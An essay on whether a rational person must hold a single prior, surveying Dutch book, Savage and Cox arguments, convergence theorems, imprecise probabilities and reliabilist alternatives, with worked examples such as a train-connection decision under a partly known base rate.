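Harrell's claim is therefore correct for people who share the analysis prior, and he recommends simulations for those who don't. A regulator seldom shares a company's prior exactly, and a bound on Type I error doesn't require them to agree on a prior. To keep that bound while looking at the data as often as they like, they can use the company's prior to build an e-value instead of a posterior, but they will then need stronger data to declare success.

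## What this implies for reasoning under uncertainty

Whether a rational person must have a prior matters more for personal belief than for statistical practice. A statistician can choose a method to suit each job, but someone deciding whether to believe a witness has only one set of beliefs to work from. The labels "Bayesian" and "frequentist" are a poor guide here because they combine three questions: what a probability is, how to draw conclusions from data, and how to judge those conclusions.

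The mathematician Andrew Critch complains in *Frequentist vs Bayesian breakdown* that people expect the answers to such questions to go together. He treats his own expectations as probabilities. But if he trusts a model and expects its parameters to change from one situation to the next, he will probably use a method most people call frequentist.

The philosopher Jon Williamson combines the answers differently, by taking a degree of belief from a confidence interval instead of a prior. Metzger's *Unsolicited Discussion on Statistics, Epistemology, and Objective Bayesianism* describes an example in which someone at a T-junction has watched 59 of 100 cars turn left. They will act on the assumption that the next car turns left only if they believe it to a degree of at least 0.75. Williamson uses 0.75 as the confidence level too. The 75% confidence interval for the chance of a left turn runs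 from about 0.53 to 0.65, and he recommends the least committal value in it, the one closest to ½. The observer should therefore believe to degree 0.53 that the car will turn left, and shouldn't act on that assumption.

| | A probability is | Route to a conclusion | Standard for judging it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neyman | a frequency | tests and confidence intervals | error rates |
| A doctor who knows how common a disease is | a frequency | Bayes' theorem | frequencies among patients |
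| Savage | a personal degree of belief | Bayes' theorem | coherence |
| Williamson | a rational degree of belief | a confidence interval, then its least committal value | protection against losses |

Even people who call themselves Bayesians disagree on many issues. In a letter to a statistics journal, *46656 Varieties of Bayesians* (1971), I. J. Good listed eleven issues that divide them. Four have two possible answers, six have three, and one has four, which makes 2⁴ × 3⁶ × 4 = 46,656 combinations. Good remarked that this was more than the number of professional statisticians, so some categories must be empty. His Bayesians may use exact probabilities or only inequalities between them, and may use non-Bayesian methods as well as Bayes' theorem. They share only the belief that it usually makes sense to speak of the probability of a hypothesis, and some effort to be consistent. Although the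 total includes answers that fit together badly, agreeing to give hypotheses probabilities still leaves most of the issues on Good's list undecided.

### Arguments that a rational person has a prior

The best-known argument is that a bookmaker can arrange a sure loss, or "Dutch book", for anyone whose betting prices break the rules of probability, as with the two horses in the first section. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, Kemeny and Lehman independently proved the converse in 1955, that no finite set of bets guarantees a loss if the prices obey the rules.

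The argument assumes that people will bet at the prices that match their beliefs, but they can refuse. The philosopher Alan Hájek also pointed out that the same incoherent prices would let a generous bookmaker give them a sure gain. A better defense is that the sure loss is a symptom of inconsistent values. The person in the horse example valued two separate bets more highly than a single bet with the same payoffs. This is inconsistent even without a bookmaker, provided that the value of two bets together is the sum of their separate values.

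Coherence can also be too strict a requirement. The number 1,000,003 is prime, so anyone who would sell a bet that it is prime for less than the full payoff is open to a sure loss. Yet someone who has checked only that it isn't divisible by 2, 3 or 5 could sensibly give a probability of about 27% that it is prime, which is roughly the share of primes among numbers of that size that pass the same check.

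These bets concern beliefs at one moment. To show that people should also update by Bayes' theorem, philosophers use bets spread over time. Gallow (2019), in *Diachronic Dutch Books and Evidential Import*, notes that the proofs need substantial assumptions about which evidence a person might receive.

Savage began with choices instead of prices. In a 1954 book, he proved that if a person's preferences among actions satisfy certain axioms, the person chooses as if maximizing expected utility under a single probability distribution. One axiom is that the person can rank any two actions. Another, the sure-thing principle, is that a choice between two actions shouldn't depend on cases in which both have the same outcome.

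Daniel Ellsberg described a choice in which many people break the sure-thing principle. An urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 others, which are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but would rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". If r, b and y are the probabilities of the colors, these preferences require

$$r > b \qquad \text{and} \qquad b + y > r + y$$

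which is impossible. Savage has to call these people irrational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) explains how their choices could be reasonable if they give blue a range of probabilities from 0 to 2/3 and prefer bets whose chances they know.

In 1946 the physicist Richard Cox offered an argument without bets or preferences. He assumed that a single number measures how plausible a statement is, and that the plausibility of "A and B" is a function F of the plausibility of A and the plausibility of B given A. There are two ways to work out the plausibility of "A and B and C", and they must agree:

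$$F(F(x,y),z) = F(x,F(y,z))$$

If F is continuous and increasing, some rescaling of the plausibilities turns F into multiplication, which gives the product rule of probability. A similar assumption about "not A" makes the probabilities of A and "not A" add up to one.

*Contra Yudkowsky's Ideal Bayesian*, a later forum post, objects that Cox's original theorem doesn't cover even the roll of a die, because the proof needs an equation to hold over a continuous range of plausibilities and a die has only a few. Later versions repair the proof by adding assumptions. People who favor imprecise beliefs reject an earlier step, the assumption that a single number can represent how plausible a claim is.

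None of these arguments determines the prior. A tester who gives the tea-tasting student a 1/3 chance of having the talent and one who gives her 1/100 can both be coherent, satisfy Savage's axioms and follow Cox's rules. A tester who is certain that the student is guessing, and stays certain however many answers she gets right, can also meet all three standards.

### Whether evidence washes out the prior

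Many Bayesians reply that the choice of prior matters less as evidence accumulates. After five correct cups out of five, the two testers' probabilities were 79% and 7%. After 30 correct out of 40 in total, they would be 99% and 65%, and after 75 out of 100, both would be above 99.9%.

In 1962 David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a general theorem of this kind. Let P and Q be two people's probabilities for an endless sequence of observations. Suppose that P gives a positive probability to every event to which Q does. Then, with probability one according to Q,

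$$\sup_A \left|\,P(A \mid x_1,\dots,x_n) - Q(A \mid x_1,\dots,x_n)\,\right| \;\to\; 0$$

where A can be any event, including one about the whole infinite future. If the condition also holds in the other direction, each person is certain that their opinions will merge. The theorem doesn't say how long this will take.

The condition that two people agree on what is possible can fail for ordinary opinions. Suppose one person is certain that a coin is exactly fair and another has a flat prior on its chance of heads. After 500 heads in 1,000 tosses, both give the next toss a 50% chance of heads. But the first is certain that the proportion of heads will settle at exactly ½ in the long run, while the second gives this a probability of zero, as a flat prior does for any single value. No finite number of tosses will change either opinion. The two people still agree on every forecast that can be checked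 soon, which may be enough.

The philosopher Gordon Belot raises a deeper objection in *Objectivity and Bias*. He imagines someone who sees an endless sequence of zeros and ones, one digit at a time, and has to say whether the long-run share of zeros is ½. Any finite stretch of digits is compatible with either answer. Suppose the observer is open-minded, meaning that whatever they have seen so far, some further digits would change their answer. We can then build a sequence on which they never settle, by adding digits until they say yes, then digits until they say no, and so on forever.

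Every Bayesian gives such failures a total probability of zero. Yet for an open-minded observer the failures are typical, in the mathematical sense that a typical continuous curve is too jagged to have a slope anywhere. Belot thinks a reasonable person facing this problem would admit that their method may well fail, but that a Bayesian can't admit this.

The objection depends on whether "typical" in this sense has any bearing on what will happen. Sequences in which half the digits are zeros are rare in the same sense, but a fair coin produces such a sequence with probability one. A Bayesian who has good reason to think that a fair coin generated the digits can therefore ignore the failures Belot describes. Someone with no such reason is certain of success only because of the prior, and can't offer that certainty as independent support for it.

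Doob's theorem, another convergence result, has the same weakness. It guarantees that a Bayesian will find the true parameter, except in cases to which the prior gives a total probability of zero. *Contra Yudkowsky's Ideal Bayesian* points out that when the unknown is a whole curve or distribution, there may be very many exceptions, and the theorem gives no way to check whether the truth is one of them.

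### Beliefs without an exact number

If no argument settles which prior to use, perhaps people shouldn't always have exactly one. John Maynard Keynes held in 1921 that some probabilities can't be given a number, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical appendix* recounts. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, gives an example that seems to support him. A stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a second tube of toothpaste out of a bag, and you have to say how probable it is that the next object will also be toothpaste. No statistics or symmetries help, so "between 10% and 80%" seems a better answer than 54%. The philosopher Mark Kaplan argues that precision is the wrong ideal in such cases, even for someone who could calculate without limit, because an exact figure goes beyond the evidence.

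Formally, such a person has a set of priors and updates each of them by Bayes' theorem. Elga argues that this leads to bad decisions. Suppose someone offers the observer two bets, one straight after the other:

| Bet | If the object is toothpaste | If it isn't | Average gain at 10% | Average gain at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | lose €10 | win €15 | €12.50 | −€5 |
| B | win €15 | lose €10 | −€7.50 | €10 |

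Each bet is attractive under some of the priors and unattractive under others, so it seems permissible to refuse A and then B. But anyone who takes both is sure to gain €5, and the observer knows in advance that both will be offered. Elga concludes that a perfectly rational person has exact probabilities, although different people may have different ones.

The observer could bet according to the middle of the range, 45%. Elga replies that a ticket that pays €100 if the object is toothpaste would then be worth exactly €45 to them, which brings back the false precision. Isaac Levi, who defended imprecise beliefs, accepted that a rational person may refuse both bets. In *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, Chandler denies that Elga has made the case against imprecise beliefs.

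The observer could also choose a plan for both bets at the start. Taking both is better than refusing both under every prior in the set, so they would rule out refusing both. This is awkward if they refuse A anyway, because they must then take B, which they could have refused had it been the only offer. Elga's example therefore counts more against deciding one bet at a time than against having a range of priors. But people with a range need a rule that takes their earlier choices into account, whereas refusing both is never permissible under a single prior.

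Vallinder's *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia* examines another problem, which concerns learning. Someone who knows nothing about a coin might adopt every Beta prior for its chance of heads. The probability of heads on the next toss then ranges from 0 to 1. It still does after 90 heads in 100 tosses, because the set includes priors strong enough to outweigh any given amount of data. If the person keeps only the priors that carry the weight of two tosses, the same data narrow the range to between 0.88 and 0.90. But knowing nothing about the coin gives them no reason to choose a weight of two tosses over twenty.

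Evidence can even widen a range of probabilities. As a result, someone with imprecise beliefs may want to pay to avoid free information before making a decision, a puzzle Bradley and Steele (2016) discuss in *Can free evidence be bad?*

### Laws and tools

Someone may accept a single prior as the ideal without thinking that people should try to calculate with one. Yudkowsky takes this view in *Toolbox-thinking and Law-thinking*. His example is a maze, which has a shortest path even if nobody inside can find it. A walker who can't remember many turns may do best to keep one hand on the wall, though this will usually take longer. The shortest path is still a standard for comparing routes, even though knowing it exists doesn't tell the walker which way to turn. Yudkowsky thinks Bayes' theorem is a similar standard, and he compares it to the Carnot cycle, an ideal heat engine that no real engine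 can surpass.

In *A Fervent Defense of Frequentist Statistics*, Steinhardt says he would rather work on matching reality than on internal consistency. He imagines a trader about to run profitable code when a colleague insists on first checking that no subset of the trades loses money. Yudkowsky replied in the comments that if a principle inherently leads to Dutch books, some of its answers must be wrong, even for someone with unlimited computing power and well-calibrated prior knowledge.

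Steinhardt also compares the guarantees of frequentist and Bayesian methods. A typical frequentist guarantee limits the method's error, assuming that at least one model in some class is good. The corresponding Bayesian guarantee is that no other method will do better if the data came from the prior, which Steinhardt thinks is very rarely true.

*Contra Yudkowsky’s Ideal Bayesian* argues against the comparison with engines. No engine beats Carnot's, but a method that ignores coherence can match or beat a Bayesian at approaching the truth, or at being right 95% of the time when it claims to be. For example, if θ is 3, the Bayesian estimate from a single measurement with the standard normal prior has an expected squared error of 2.5, compared with 1 for the measurement alone. The Bayesian estimate is guaranteed to do better only on average over the prior.

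The limit on a heat engine depends on two temperatures that anyone can measure, but the limit on an estimate depends on a prior. Yudkowsky's condition that prior knowledge be well calibrated resolves this in principle, but people often want a guarantee because they doubt that they have such knowledge. Someone who accepts a worse average under their prior to protect against that prior being bad has a different aim, and isn't failing at an attempt to approximate the Bayesian answer.

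The two participants in the dialogue *On Frequentism and Bayesian Dogma* (2023) came close to agreeing. One compared Bayesianism to Newtonian mechanics, which is very accurate in some domains and wrong in others. The other considered it the best anyone could do if there were no limits on computation, proof and self-knowledge. They agreed in a joint statement that frequentism usefully describes methods people can actually run, that Bayesianism strictly applies only when computation is unlimited, and that a better theory would describe real methods and also help people choose among them. They didn't agree on how important it is to have beliefs that aren't probabilities.

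### Reliability before degrees of belief

Some philosophers treat reliability as the source of justification, not as a substitute for an ideal. Clifton argues in *Reliable credence and the foundations of statistics* that a degree of belief is justified if it comes from the most reliable method available. Which method is most reliable depends on the class of models considered and on how reliability is measured, for example by the worst case or by a weighted average.

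On this account a prior is one more input, and it should be included only if it makes the estimate more accurate. Suppose an expert guesses θ before the measurement, and the analyst reports the average of the guess and the measurement. The measurement alone has an expected squared error of 1. If the expert's errors have a mean square of e and are independent of the measurement error, the average has an expected squared error of (1 + e)/4. Including the guess therefore helps only if e is below 3, meaning the expert's typical error is less than about 1.7 times the instrument's. An analyst with a record of the expert's past guesses can check this.

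Clifton still ends up with degrees of belief, whereas Neyman did without them and spoke of "inductive behavior", in which a person acts as if a hypothesis is false because the rule used to reject it rarely leads to mistakes.

Belot's endless sequence is a problem for this approach too. One method always guesses that only zeros will follow the digits seen so far. It is perfectly reliable in the sense that its guesses get closer and closer to the true sequence, since each new digit corrects the next place. But every guess implies that the long-run share of zeros is 100%, so if the digits in fact alternate between zero and one, the method is always wrong about the share. Someone who trusts methods only for their long-run reliability should then believe each guess but not what it implies about the share. A cleverer method doesn't solve this, because Belot proves that no method is reliable for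 the question about the share.

If one hypothesis implies another, the implied one must be at least as probable. A person can do without degrees of belief when a reliable rule answers a single question, such as whether a factory should accept or reject a batch. Doing without them is harder when the answers to many questions have to be consistent with each other.

### A forecast with a partly known base rate

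A traveler has a train ticket with a tight connection, and missing it would mean paying €100 for a hotel. The railway says only that the first train is delayed long enough for passengers to miss the connection on 10% to 40% of days, depending on the season. Today the station board shows a warning. Such warnings appear before 60% of these long delays and 20% of other journeys, so the warning triples the odds of a long delay. A prior of 10% becomes a posterior of 25%, 25% becomes 50%, and 40% becomes 67%.

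The traveler can pay a fee to switch to an earlier train, which is certain to make the connection. The advice depends on the fee and on the rule:

| Fee | Single prior of 25% | Every prior from 10% to 40% | Worst prior in that range | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €20 | switch | switch | switch | switch |
| €40 | switch | no verdict | switch | switch |
| €60 | keep the ticket | no verdict | switch | switch |
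| €80 | keep the ticket | keep the ticket | keep the ticket | switch |

With a single prior, the traveler compares the fee with an expected loss of €50. Across the whole set of priors, the expected loss ranges from €25 to €67, so they all lead to the same decision only when the fee is outside that range. A traveler who guards against the worst prior switches for any fee below €67, while one who guards against the worst outcome ignores both the base rate and the warning and would pay €99.

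Even "worst case" can mean different things. If switching costs €60, a traveler who switches needlessly wastes €60, while one who keeps the ticket and misses the connection loses €40 more than necessary. Minimizing the largest avoidable loss, or regret, therefore means keeping the ticket.

Before choosing a rule, the traveler should check whether the advice changes within the range of possible base rates. With a fee of €20 or €80, it doesn't, so the traveler doesn't need to settle on a prior. With a fee of €60, the advice changes when the base rate passes one third. The traveler then needs to know only whether today's rate is above or below one third, and a conductor may know whether this is the bad season.

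It also matters how often the decision will come up. A commuter can record delays and soon have a base rate that is a counted frequency, like the doctor's. Over many trips, the average loss matters more than the worst one.

Caution makes more sense if missing the connection means missing an operation. But the traveler doesn't need a worst-case rule to be cautious, only to value the loss at far more than €100. If the loss is €1,000, the expected loss is €250 even under the most optimistic prior in the range, so switching for €60 is easily worth it.

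Finally, someone else may have to accept the decision. An employer who pays the fee may not share the traveler's 25% prior, but has little reason to object to a choice that is right for every base rate the railway considers possible.
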